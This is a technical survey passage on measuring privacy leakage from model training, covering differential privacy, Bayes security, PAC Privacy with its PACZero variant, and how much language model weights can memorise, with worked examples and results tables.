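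That conclusion needs some care. Within one kind of noise, ε and capacity both rise as the noise shrinks, so both track the error. Only comparisons between the two kinds can show whether capacity is the better predictor, and the result depends on the choice of secret. For a single example, the Gaussian noise at ε = 0.49 (σ = 1.23) has a capacity of about 95 nats, and the directional noise at ε = 173 (κ = 500) has 491. By that measure the Gaussian should be safer, but its error was lower on both datasets. However, directional noise acts on the whole averaged gradient, so its 491 nats cover the entire batch. The Gaussian's capacity for the entire batch is about 9,900 nats, which correctly ranks it as less safe.

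Even then there are exceptions. In batches of 16 on Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian with σ = 1.23 has a batch capacity of about 1,480 nats, against 297 for directional noise with κ = 300. Yet the Gaussian left a slightly larger error (2.80 against 2.77) and gave a more accurate classifier (57% against 53%). Together, these results go against the paper's claim that directional noise protects better even at equal accuracy. Directional noise also generally hurt accuracy. At ε = 0.49 and a batch size of 128, accuracy on MNIST was 33% with directional noise and 87% with the Gaussian.

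The experiment supports the claim that ε alone is a poor guide when comparing different kinds of noise. It is weaker evidence that capacity is a good guide, and the 2024 paper says that a lower capacity need not mean a larger squared error. The test covers one small network, two easy datasets and one attack with access to a single update out of roughly 1,400. An older attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, failed in preliminary runs under even the lightest noise of either kind. A better attack might have succeeded under the same noise, which is a reason to prefer bounds that cover every attack.

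### Bayes security

Another measure from quantitative information flow asks how much closer to certainty an observer gets. Suppose the chance of guessing a secret is V before the observation and V′ after it. The observer's advantage is

(V′ − V) / (1 − V)

which is 0 if the observation was no help and 1 if it settled the matter. Bayes security, written β*, is 1 minus the largest advantage over all priors. Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, who studied the measure in *Bayes Security* (2020), prove that the worst prior always puts even odds on just two secrets, the two that are easiest to tell apart. They also prove that

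β* = 1 − (largest total variation distance between two rows of the channel)

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the program that reports a bit truthfully three times in four, the probability of a report of 1 is 3/4 in one row and 1/4 in the other, so β* is 1/2. Direct calculation gives the same value, because the probability of a correct guess rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which is half of the way from 1/2 to 1.

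In one step of DP-SGD, the hardest pair of examples to protect has clipped gradients of 1 and −1, or gradients of length 1 in opposite directions when there are many weights. Adding noise with standard deviation σ gives two bell curves whose centres are 2 apart. The total variation distance between them is erf(1/(σ√2)), where erf is the error function. At σ = 1 this distance is 0.68, and an observer with even odds between the two examples guesses correctly 84% of the time. At σ = 4 it is 0.20, and the observer is right 60% of the time. Clipped gradients are never more than 2 apart, so these figures are the same for any number of weights. Sampling at rate q multiplies the distance by q. The distance also limits integrity violations, because it is the most by which swapping one example can change the probability of any result of the step.

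Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, extend this to an observer who sees the noisy gradient at each of T steps. The example may or may not be in each batch, so the observations follow a mixture of 2^T bell curves, one for every pattern of appearances. They replace the mixture with a single bell curve centred on its average and obtain

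β* ≈ 1 − erf(q√T / (σ√2))

A developer can use this formula to choose settings before training. To limit an observer who starts with even odds to a 51% chance of guessing correctly after 5,000 steps, β* must be 0.98, which requires q to be at most about 0.00035σ.

The formula is an approximation and not a strict guarantee. The proof establishes only that the error is of the order of √(qT)/σ, which is about 7 for fifty epochs at σ = 1. That is too large to be useful, since β* never exceeds 1. The evidence for the formula's accuracy is a comparison with a slower, more exact numerical method. For σ of at least 1, the two differed by no more than 0.01 up to 50 epochs and by about 0.02 at 100. For σ below 1 the error was large, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using the formula there.

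They also bound a narrower threat, in which the observer knows a person's record except for one attribute. A formula that doesn't use the data can't guarantee better protection against this threat, because two values of the attribute might produce opposite gradients. So during training, their program computes each record's gradient for every possible value of the attribute and finds the largest difference. On a census dataset with age as the secret, the bound on the probability of guessing correctly between two values was 53%, compared with 56% for guessing which of two records was in the training data. On a shopping dataset with one purchase as the secret, the figures were 51% and 57%. A developer who worries only about attributes could therefore add less noise. If membership is also sensitive, the computed bound should stay private, because it can reveal who was in the data.

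Bayes security has the opposite weakness to capacity. A program that publishes a record in full 2% of the time and otherwise prints nothing has β* = 0.98, the same as a program that slightly blurs every answer. Capacity distinguishes the two, because 2% of a million possible records gives K of about 20,000. Bayes security also gives a loose bound on an attacker who accuses only when very sure. In one setting from Cherubin and colleagues, the attacker may wrongly accuse 1% of non-members. The Bayes security bound on the share of members correctly identified is then 3.8%, while a finer analysis lowers it to 1.2%.

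### An observer who sees only the final weights

Both approaches assume that the observer sees noisy gradients, as a federated server does. Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the final weights. Because these weights can be computed from the gradients and the starting weights, the bounds of Cherubin and colleagues also apply to this person, but they may greatly overstate the risk.

Cherubin and colleagues tried to prove a tighter bound for an observer who sees only the final weights, but report that they failed. An observer who sees every gradient already has whatever an example revealed at the step that used it, so the example's later effects on other gradients add nothing new. An observer of the final weights hasn't seen that earlier gradient, so the later effects could leak information about the example. They tried to account for this by tracking the probability that the example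 had already affected the weights. With q = 1/1,000, that probability passes 95% after 3,000 steps, so nearly every later gradient counts as contaminated and the bound becomes trivial. This is the same problem as in ordinary training, where the label spreads to every weight, and it arises here even though every step adds noise.

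## Differential privacy as graded noninterference over a whole run

Differential privacy limits what an entire training run can reveal about one unit of data. If ε and δ are both zero, the whole dataset could be replaced, one unit at a time, without changing the probability of any outcome. An observer who isn't allowed to read the data therefore learns nothing about it. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, conclude that differential privacy with ε = 0 is identical to noninterference.

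Wutschitz and colleagues assume for this equivalence that each user may read whatever they contribute, because differential privacy groups data by who contributed it, while access control groups it by who may read it. Even then, the equivalence fits a single model released to everyone better than a system that answers each user differently. For example, a retrieval system can quote Alice's document to Bob, who has permission to read it, and still satisfy noninterference. Differential privacy with ε and δ both zero would not allow any answer to Bob to depend on Alice's document.

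A model trained with ε = δ = 0 has learned nothing from the private data. Useful training needs a larger ε, and someone has to decide how large it may be.

### Private training as declassification

Wutschitz and colleagues propose treating that decision as declassification. A developer trains a model on public data in the ordinary way, then fine-tunes it on private documents with DP-SGD. If the operator judges ε and δ small enough, the label on the weights changes from "only people who may read every document" to "public". The model's answers then inherit only the label of the user's query, which may contain secrets.

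This kind of declassification specifies how much the program may release about each contributor, but not which facts. A policy that lets a payroll program publish an average salary specifies the statistic to be released, whereas one that permits training at ε = 1 guarantees only that no single contributor's data can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of about 2.7, apart from the allowance δ.

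The proposal also requires the developer to keep a record of privacy loss for as long as the data exists. Once the developer has used up the agreed ε, it can't train a later model on the same people's data without a larger budget. The developer could reserve some of the budget for later models, but each model then needs more noise.

The privacy accounting can also miss some releases. ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* describes a common practice of choosing the clipping length by training once without noise and looking at the lengths of the gradients. This choice depends on private data, so it can leak information that the accounting misses unless the developer includes it.

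### From ε to leakage

A guarantee with δ = 0 puts a simple cap on the Bayes capacity K. Fix every record except one, and let each row of the channel's table be a possible value of that record. Pick any row r. Differential privacy keeps every entry in a column within a factor e^ε of the entry in row r, so the column's maximum is within that factor too. Since row r adds up to 1,

K = Σ_y max_x C(y|x) ≤ e^ε · Σ_y C(y|r) = e^ε

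If all n records are secret, at most n single-record changes turn any dataset into any other. Each change alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so K ≤ e^(nε).

These caps are often loose. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, sharpen the cap for a record with v possible values. In the worst case, each value has its own output, which it produces with some probability m. Differential privacy keeps the other v − 1 entries in that row at m/e^ε or more. The row adds up to 1, so m can be at most e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε), and adding up the v column maxima gives

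K ≤ v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)

The program that reports a bit truthfully three times in four has e^ε = 3, because its probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 differ by a factor of 3. The simple cap on its capacity is 3, while the sharper cap is 2 · 3/4 = 1.5, which is the program's exact capacity. For records with very many possible values, the two caps are almost the same.

*Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Barthe and Köpf, 2011) was the first paper to study this kind of leakage for a whole database. It proved that no single limit can cover databases of every size, but left the best limit for each size open. Alvim and colleagues proved that the best limit for n records is the one-record cap raised to the power n. Their paper *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms* (2015) gives the example of a database holding one yes-or-no answer from each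 of 100 people, with ε = 5. The leakage can reach 99.03 of the 100 bits, so an observer could have a better than even chance of guessing all 100 answers correctly. The simple cap of e^(nε) allows 721 bits, more than the database holds.

Gaussian noise needs a δ above zero, and then a rare failure can reveal a record completely. If an observer's best chance of guessing the record was p beforehand, the same argument limits it afterwards to

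e^ε · p + δ

because the entries in any row can exceed e^ε times those in row r by at most δ in total. Capacity is less informative here, because even a tiny chance of publishing the whole record makes K enormous when there are very many possible records.

Low leakage does not imply differential privacy. A program that publishes a secret bit once in a million runs has a capacity of only 1.000001, but it is not differentially private for any finite ε when δ = 0, because it can never output 1 when the bit is 0. Alvim and colleagues suggest that average leakage suits a company, which can spread the cost of rare incidents, while differential privacy suits an individual, for whom one breach may be a disaster.

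### Adding up the steps

If each of T steps satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε₀, the whole run satisfies it with parameter Tε₀, because the probability ratios multiply. This holds even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand steps at ε₀ = 0.01 give ε = 100, which is practically no protection.

That sum assumes that every step gives the observer the strongest possible evidence, always in the same direction. In a real run, noise makes some steps point towards the true record and others away from it, so much of the evidence cancels. The advanced composition theorem takes this into account by allowing a small extra probability of failure, δ′. In the form quoted by Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, it gives

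ε = ε₀ · √(2T ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)

For the same 10,000 steps and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 5.8.

Gaussian noise allows an even tighter calculation, using Rényi divergence. This measures how far apart two distributions are, and a parameter α sets how heavily it counts large probability ratios. If σ is the noise divided by the largest change that one record can cause, a step on the full dataset costs α/(2σ²). The costs of successive steps add up, and after T steps

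ε = T · α/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

The developer picks the α that gives the smallest ε. In the ICLR Blogposts example, a small network was trained to classify digits from 5,000 images with ε = 1. It did poorly after 100 steps when the noise was calculated with advanced composition, but learned successfully in 200 steps with the Rényi calculation.

Random sampling further reduces the privacy loss from each step. If an example enters the batch with probability q, the loss per step falls to roughly q²α/σ². For q = 1/1,000, that is 500,000 times less than for a full-dataset step with the same σ. But each example makes up a larger share of the average in a smaller batch, so the same noise in the average gradient corresponds to a smaller σ. With n records, a clipping length of 1, and noise of standard deviation s in the average gradient, σ is sn for the full dataset but only sqn for a sampled batch.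 The privacy loss per step is then about α/(2s²n²) on the full dataset and α/(s²n²) with sampling, so q cancels. By this rough formula, the main benefit of sampling is that each step needs only a fraction q of the computation. More exact numerical calculations show that sampling also somewhat reduces the noise needed.

### When only the final weights are released

All this accounting assumes that the observer sees the weights after every step. The one-weight model shows how much hiding the earlier weights can help. Suppose it trains on n numbers between 0 and 1 with average m, uses all of them at every step, and adds noise with standard deviation s to the weight:

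w ← (1 − η)w + ηm + noise

Changing one number by 1 shifts m by 1/n. We can measure an observer's evidence of that change by the squared shift divided by the noise variance. This ratio determines the Rényi divergence. An observer who sees every weight gains η²/(n²s²) of evidence from each step, so the total grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

In the final weight, the effects of old steps fade while each step adds new noise. As training continues, the total shift approaches 1/n, the variance approaches s²/(2η − η²), and the evidence approaches (2η − η²)/(n²s²). For η = 0.1, this limit equals the evidence from 19 visible steps.

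Researchers have proved similar limits for larger classes of models. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) covers training in small batches when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, like the loss in this example). *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gives a limit for a variant of the algorithm with non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

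Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, also drop the requirement that the training loss be convex, or bowl-shaped. They assume that the program keeps the weights inside a bounded region and that the gradient doesn't change too abruptly as the weights move. The weights of two runs can then never be further apart than the width of the region, and noise from later steps helps to hide the gap. Without convexity, the privacy loss takes longer to level off and ends up higher, perhaps too high to be useful if the region is wide compared with the noise. Chien and Li do not claim that neural networks in general meet their condition on the gradient.

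Annamalai shows that some such condition is necessary. He constructs a non-convex loss for which each gradient step adds new evidence to the total already stored in the weight. The final weight therefore reveals as much as all the weights together, and the leakage he measured matched the theoretical maximum. This is consistent with Chien and Li's result because Annamalai places no limit on how abruptly the gradient may change.

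With the losses used in practice, most tests have found less leakage from the final weights than the theory allows. A developer who wants a proven bound for a deep network should still quote the ε for all the steps, even when releasing only the final weights.

### Repeated and correlated facts

The guarantee weakens when several units of data change together. Applying the definition k times turns ε into kε and δ into

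δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This is group privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one record and about 22,000 for ten.

Units change together when they contain the same fact, such as a product's launch date that appears in an announcement and in fifty people's calendars. If the unit is one document, only the group guarantee for all those documents protects the date. Treating all of one person's writing as a unit doesn't solve the problem, because many people wrote about the date. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that when people communicate and collaborate, such groups can be large and unknown to the developer.

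A person can also leave traces in data that nobody would label as theirs. Tschantz and colleagues discuss an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then connect. Deleting Bob's account and all his connections leaves the connection between Alice and Charlie, which wouldn't exist without him.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest such model with public weights. Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

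The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It compares training on a sequence with training in which that sequence contributes nothing. Suppose a nine-digit account number appears in one sequence, and an observer knows all the other data. The observer's chance of guessing the number can rise from one in a billion to at most 7.5 in a billion.

However, a sequence is often not a whole document, because the training program splits long documents across sequences and packs short ones together. It can also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. If the account number appears in seven sequences, group privacy raises ε to 14, and the limit on a correct guess becomes about one in 800. With eleven sequences, the formula gives no limit. These are upper limits, so the real risk may be much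 lower, but the published ε and δ don't prove that it is.

Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing the model's next 50 tokens with the original text. It found no exact matches and no near matches (within an edit distance of 10%). Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some text. The result is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test would not detect facts that the model had learned and expressed in other words.

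The protection made the model less capable. The table gives percentage scores on ARC-E (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

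Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

### The cost in factual accuracy

Differential privacy makes it hard for a model to learn a fact that appears in only one example. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private models often state something false instead of omitting such a fact. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from the articles' titles, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

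| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights. The comparison with GPT-2 XL is more surprising, because VaultGemma did no better on the science articles even though GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, before any of them existed.

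Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the AI articles from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, but it was on the science articles. Human annotators also judged the model trained at ε = 16 less accurate, at least among the better articles, where its average truth score was 0.43, compared with 0.51 for ordinary training.

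One study measured how often a fact must appear before a differentially private model learns it, using GPT-2 and invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Over 15 epochs, the model trained without differential privacy learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 times was not enough.

The definition of differential privacy does not require that failure. By group privacy, 60 copies at ε = 13 have a combined ε of 780, which would allow the model to learn the fact perfectly. The model failed because the noise was too large compared with the signal from the repeated examples. The invented facts made up only 580 examples per epoch, so the thresholds may be much lower in a run like VaultGemma's, where each batch averages over half a million sequences.

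### Participation or content

Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy protects the content of someone's data or only hides whether that person took part. Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute and illustrate it with the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are considering whether to take part in a survey about a genetic disease.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Ada and Byron always have the same disease status, and that the survey publishes a noisy report for each of them, which is correct three times in four. Changing one person's answer changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 3. An observer who starts with even odds and sees two positive reports will put the odds that Ada has the disease at 9 to 1. If Ada had stayed out, a positive report for Byron alone would have made the odds 3 to 1.

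Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, defended it as a promise that any harmful disclosure will be about as likely whether or not a person joins. Here Ada's decision changes the odds by a factor of 3, as promised. Dwork and Moni Naor also proved that no useful release can rule out every inference about people, because an observer may have background knowledge, as in the example of Alan Turing's height. Frank McSherry, another co-inventor, distinguishes between secrets *from* you, which you supplied, and secrets *about* you, which others may work out without your help. He argues that preventing every inference of the second kind would also prevent scientific progress.

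Critics focus on what the observer ends up knowing, and the observer's odds about Ada have risen by a factor of 9. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that a privacy definition should hide all evidence that a person took part, and that the person's own record contains all of that evidence only if the records are independent. The next year they wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues also stress that an observer can use correlations to uncover sensitive information from a differentially private result.

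Other critics say that differential privacy assumes an observer who already knows every record but one. An observer who knows less can be harder to protect against, because they can learn more. Someone who already knows Byron's status, for example, has nothing left to learn about Ada's.

Tschantz and colleagues point out that both sides agree on the mathematics, and argue that the two sides are asking different questions. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of the result can change if someone changes only Ada's *answer*. That limit is causal and needs no assumption about how records are related. Changing Ada's *genes* would also change Byron's, so the effect, measured in ε, could be twice as large. A limit on what the result reveals about Ada is a claim about correlation, so it does need an assumption, such as independent records.

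Even with the definition clear, a user still has to decide which question matters. The causal limit is the relevant one for Ada, who is deciding whether to join, because the observer could still learn from Byron if she stayed out. A company that wants to declassify a model trained on its files needs to protect their content. Wutschitz and colleagues explicitly take this position and therefore require contributors to be independent. Office documents rarely meet that condition, so a small ε per document isn't enough reason to make the weights public. The company would need a guarantee that covers, as a single unit, everything bearing on one secret, such as all the files about an unannounced project.

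## Counting bits over a run: budgets, ceilings and audits

A developer can count how many bits a whole training run reveals about a secret, whereas differential privacy protects one unit of data at a time. Some methods set a budget of bits before training. Without one, the size of the weights still puts a ceiling on how many bits the run can reveal, as does the number of rewards in reinforcement learning. After training, an audit can estimate how much the run revealed.

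### PAC Privacy

Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed such a budget in *PAC Privacy* (2022). The developer first describes how the secret dataset X came about, as a probability distribution 𝒟 over possible datasets. The developer also states what counts as a successful attack, such as guessing the whole dataset or guessing whether one record is in it. A procedure is PAC private at level δ if no observer of its output succeeds with probability above 1 − δ. The observer may know 𝒟 and the procedure, and may have unlimited computing power. (This δ is the attacker's chance of failure and has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy.)

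Differential privacy assumes nothing about where the data came from, so its noise must hide the largest change that any record could cause. PAC Privacy only has to hide the differences between datasets that 𝒟 can produce. Xiao and Devadas run the procedure on many datasets from 𝒟, measure how much the outputs vary, and set the noise accordingly. This works even when nobody can analyse the procedure by hand.

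The budget itself is a limit on the mutual information between X and the output Y. Suppose an observer's best chance of success is p before seeing the output and s afterwards. Then

s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X; Y)

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probability s and p. The inequality comes from comparing the real situation with a hypothetical one in which the observer gets the output of an unrelated run, on a fresh dataset from 𝒟. The observer would then succeed with probability at most p. Mutual information is the divergence between the real situation and the hypothetical one, and looking only at whether the attack succeeded can't increase that divergence.

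For a question with even odds, such as whether a record is in the dataset, a budget of 1/4 nat caps the chance of a correct answer at about 84%, and 1/128 nat caps it at about 56%. The cap is much weaker for secrets that are hard to guess. If the observer starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret, 1/4 nat allows that chance to rise to as much as 2.7%, or 27,000 times higher.

Over a run of T steps, the chain rule splits the total:

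I(X; Y₁, …, Y_T) = Σ_t I(X; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

Each term is the information that step t adds for an observer who has seen all the earlier outputs. A step that only repeats what the observer could already work out adds zero bits.

### PACZero

Until recently nobody had applied PAC Privacy to training a large language model, because measuring how billions of weights vary across datasets takes too much computation. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reducing each training step to a single plus or minus sign.

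The procedure starts with 1,000 records and randomly forms 128 candidate subsets, with every record in exactly 64 of them. The program then picks one subset uniformly at random and keeps that choice secret for the whole run.

1. Pick a random direction in the space of weights. The choice doesn't depend on the data, so the direction can be public.
2. For each of the 1,000 records, compute the loss with the weights moved slightly along this direction and slightly against it, and take the difference.
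3. Average the differences within each of the 128 candidates, and keep only the sign of each average.
4. If every candidate that could still be the secret one has the same sign, release that sign.
5. Otherwise, pass the secret candidate's sign through a noisy channel and release the result.
6. Move the weights a fixed distance along the direction or against it, as the released sign indicates.

When all 128 candidates give the same sign at a step, the sign carries no information about which candidate is secret, because an observer who knew all 128 could have predicted it without knowing the choice.

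When the candidates disagree, releasing the true sign reveals a lot about the secret. If 96 of the 128 equally likely candidates have a plus, it reveals 0.56 nats, more than the 0.33 nats that Ertan and colleagues allow for one of their full runs. Dividing that limit over 1,000 steps leaves only 0.00033 nats for the first step. They try two channels that stay within such a limit. One adds Gaussian noise to the sign. In this example the noise needs a standard deviation of about 34, so the released sign matches the true one only about 51% of the time. The other channel reverses the sign as rarely as the limit permits. Here it releases a plus about 99.9% of the time, whatever the secret candidate's sign is, because always releasing the majority sign reveals nothing about the secret and is right for three candidates in four.

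After each noisy release, the program updates the probability that each candidate is the secret one, just as an observer would. It also divides the unused budget among the remaining steps, so a step that uses none of its share leaves more for later ones.

Setting the budget to zero gives two further variants. When the candidates' signs differ, one variant releases the result of a coin toss and the other releases the majority sign. Neither uses the secret candidate's sign on such a step, so the whole run carries no information about which candidate the program picked.

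#### Results

Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and to answer questions about a passage (SQuAD). For each model and task, they tried training all the weights and training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen model, which makes 16 settings. The table shows results for two of the models with all weights trained. Scores are percentages: accuracy for sentiment, and F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, for questions. The PACZero rows use the channel that reverses signs as rarely as possible, or its zero-budget form. DP-AggZO is a differentially private method that also uses random directions but combines 16 at each step.

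| Method | Cap on membership guesses | Sentiment, OPT-6.7B | Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, OPT-6.7B | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AggZO, ε = 2 | 88% | 93.8 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| PACZero, 0.33 nats | 88% | 91.4 | 93.1 | 76.7 | 87.8 |
| PACZero, zero nats | 50% | 91.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 87.8 |
| No protection, one direction per step | None | 93.6 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 89.0 |

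Across all 16 settings, the zero-budget variant that follows the majority scored at most 1.95 points below the unprotected reference, and in seven it scored higher. The reference is a modest baseline, though. On questions with OPT-6.7B, DP-AggZO beat the reference by almost 8 points while providing differential privacy, presumably because it uses 16 directions per step instead of one.

PACZero compares more favorably with differentially private training when the required protection is strong. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the sentiment task, the best differentially private run at ε ≤ 1 reached 86.9%, while the two zero-budget variants reached 90.1% and 89.8%. In the same setting, the size of the budget barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 88.3% and 90.5% with the Gaussian channel as the budget rose from 0.0001 to 0.68 nats. More than half the steps were unanimous and so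 used none of the budget, and most of the learning came from these steps.

#### What "zero" covers

The secret in PACZero is which of the 128 candidates the program picked. With a budget of zero, the weights reveal nothing about this choice, but they can still reveal a great deal about the 1,000 records, because every step computes the loss on all of them and a fact that appears throughout the records will influence every candidate's signs. In terms of equivalence-relation policies, the 128 candidates form one group of datasets that must look alike, but a different set of 1,000 records may look completely different.

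This standard is so weak that even the unprotected reference meets it. The reference trains on all 1,000 records and involves no secret subset, so its weights carry zero information about which subset the program might have picked. By this standard, ordinary training on all the data is perfectly private. This also makes it less surprising that the zero-budget variant does almost as well as the reference, since both learn from every record and the majority sign of 128 random halves will usually match the sign of the overall average.

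Ertan and colleagues state that a budget of zero is much weaker than differential privacy with ε = δ = 0. They leave open how much someone who doesn't know the 1,000 records could learn about them from the run. Their nine membership attacks don't answer this question, because they tested only whether an attacker could separate records in the chosen subset from the rest of the 1,000. The attacks did no better than chance, which the theorem already guarantees. A person deciding whether to let a developer put their record among the 1,000 would want to know how well an attacker can separate the 1,000 from outside records.

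A developer who wants to protect an unannounced product could choose a 𝒟 whose candidates differ in every file about the product. The bound would then cover the product, but the candidates would disagree more often wherever the product affects the loss, so fewer steps would add no bits to the total.

### How much the weights can hold

A trained model can't reveal more about its data than its weights can store. The mutual information between the data and the weights is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the size of the weight file in bits. For 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the ceiling is 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. This bound holds without added noise or any assumption about how training works.

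Training seems to use much less than this. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much it uses in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on sequences of uniformly random tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a compressor using the model can encode x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. The number of bits this saves over encoding x without the model is the number memorised. As the dataset grows, the total number of memorised bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

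Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra storage went unused. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Later estimates differ. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports 3.95 bits per trained weight for a small model with all its weights trained on random tokens, but 2.0 to 3.4 for LoRA adapters on the same model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) uses random binary sequences, some of which appear far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) uses random labels and two-layer models.

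| Source | What the model memorised | Bits per weight | Implied total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | 3.95 | 4.0 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 gigabyte |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 0.8 gigabytes |

The last column assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to the number of weights, well beyond the sizes most of these experiments covered.

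Part of the spread comes from how long and how well the researchers trained. Tan and colleagues' readings after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than those after 256,000, and the last readings were still rising slightly. The position of the trained weights also matters. With about 37,000 trained weights, adapters on the model's feed-forward layers held about 50% more information than adapters on its attention layers.

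In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity is proportional to size. They searched for the narrowest model that could memorise N random facts perfectly, for N up to about 50,000, and found that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of N. They attribute the earlier results to short training and limited tuning.

That finding does not show that the model exceeds the ceiling, because their count of weights leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity in the facts and grows with N. If each of N facts has n possible answers, there are n^N possible datasets, and a file of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b of them. A file that can store any one of these datasets perfectly therefore needs at least N · log₂ n bits in total. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that roughly √N weights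 are enough to memorise N facts. By the same count, each of those weights would have to hold roughly √N bits, far more than the 16 bits of a common format once N is large.

All the measured capacities are therefore lower bounds on what weights can store, since a better training method could store more. In an extreme case, a model with a single weight held a whole dataset in that weight's decimal digits. A developer who needs a guaranteed upper bound has to use the size of the weight file.

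Even the measured figure works out to very little per token, on average, when the dataset is very large. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold an average of 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. Consistent with this, they predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average example was included.

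But that is only an average. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold 1.8 million documents of 1,000 random tokens in full, at 16 bits per token, and nothing about the other documents. A document also doesn't have to appear often to be one of those held in full. Nguyen and colleagues found that models which had already memorised many random sequences needed fewer repetitions to memorise new ones. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, learned some new 100-bit sequences to at least 90% accuracy after seeing them once.

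File size is a more useful ceiling for small updates to a public model. A typical LoRA adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. Tan and colleagues estimate that it could hold at least 10 megabytes of data, enough for a collection of medical notes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Someone who already has the original model can learn at most 208 bits about the training data from this update. The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, and that choice could reveal almost 3 more bits.

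### Bits from rewards

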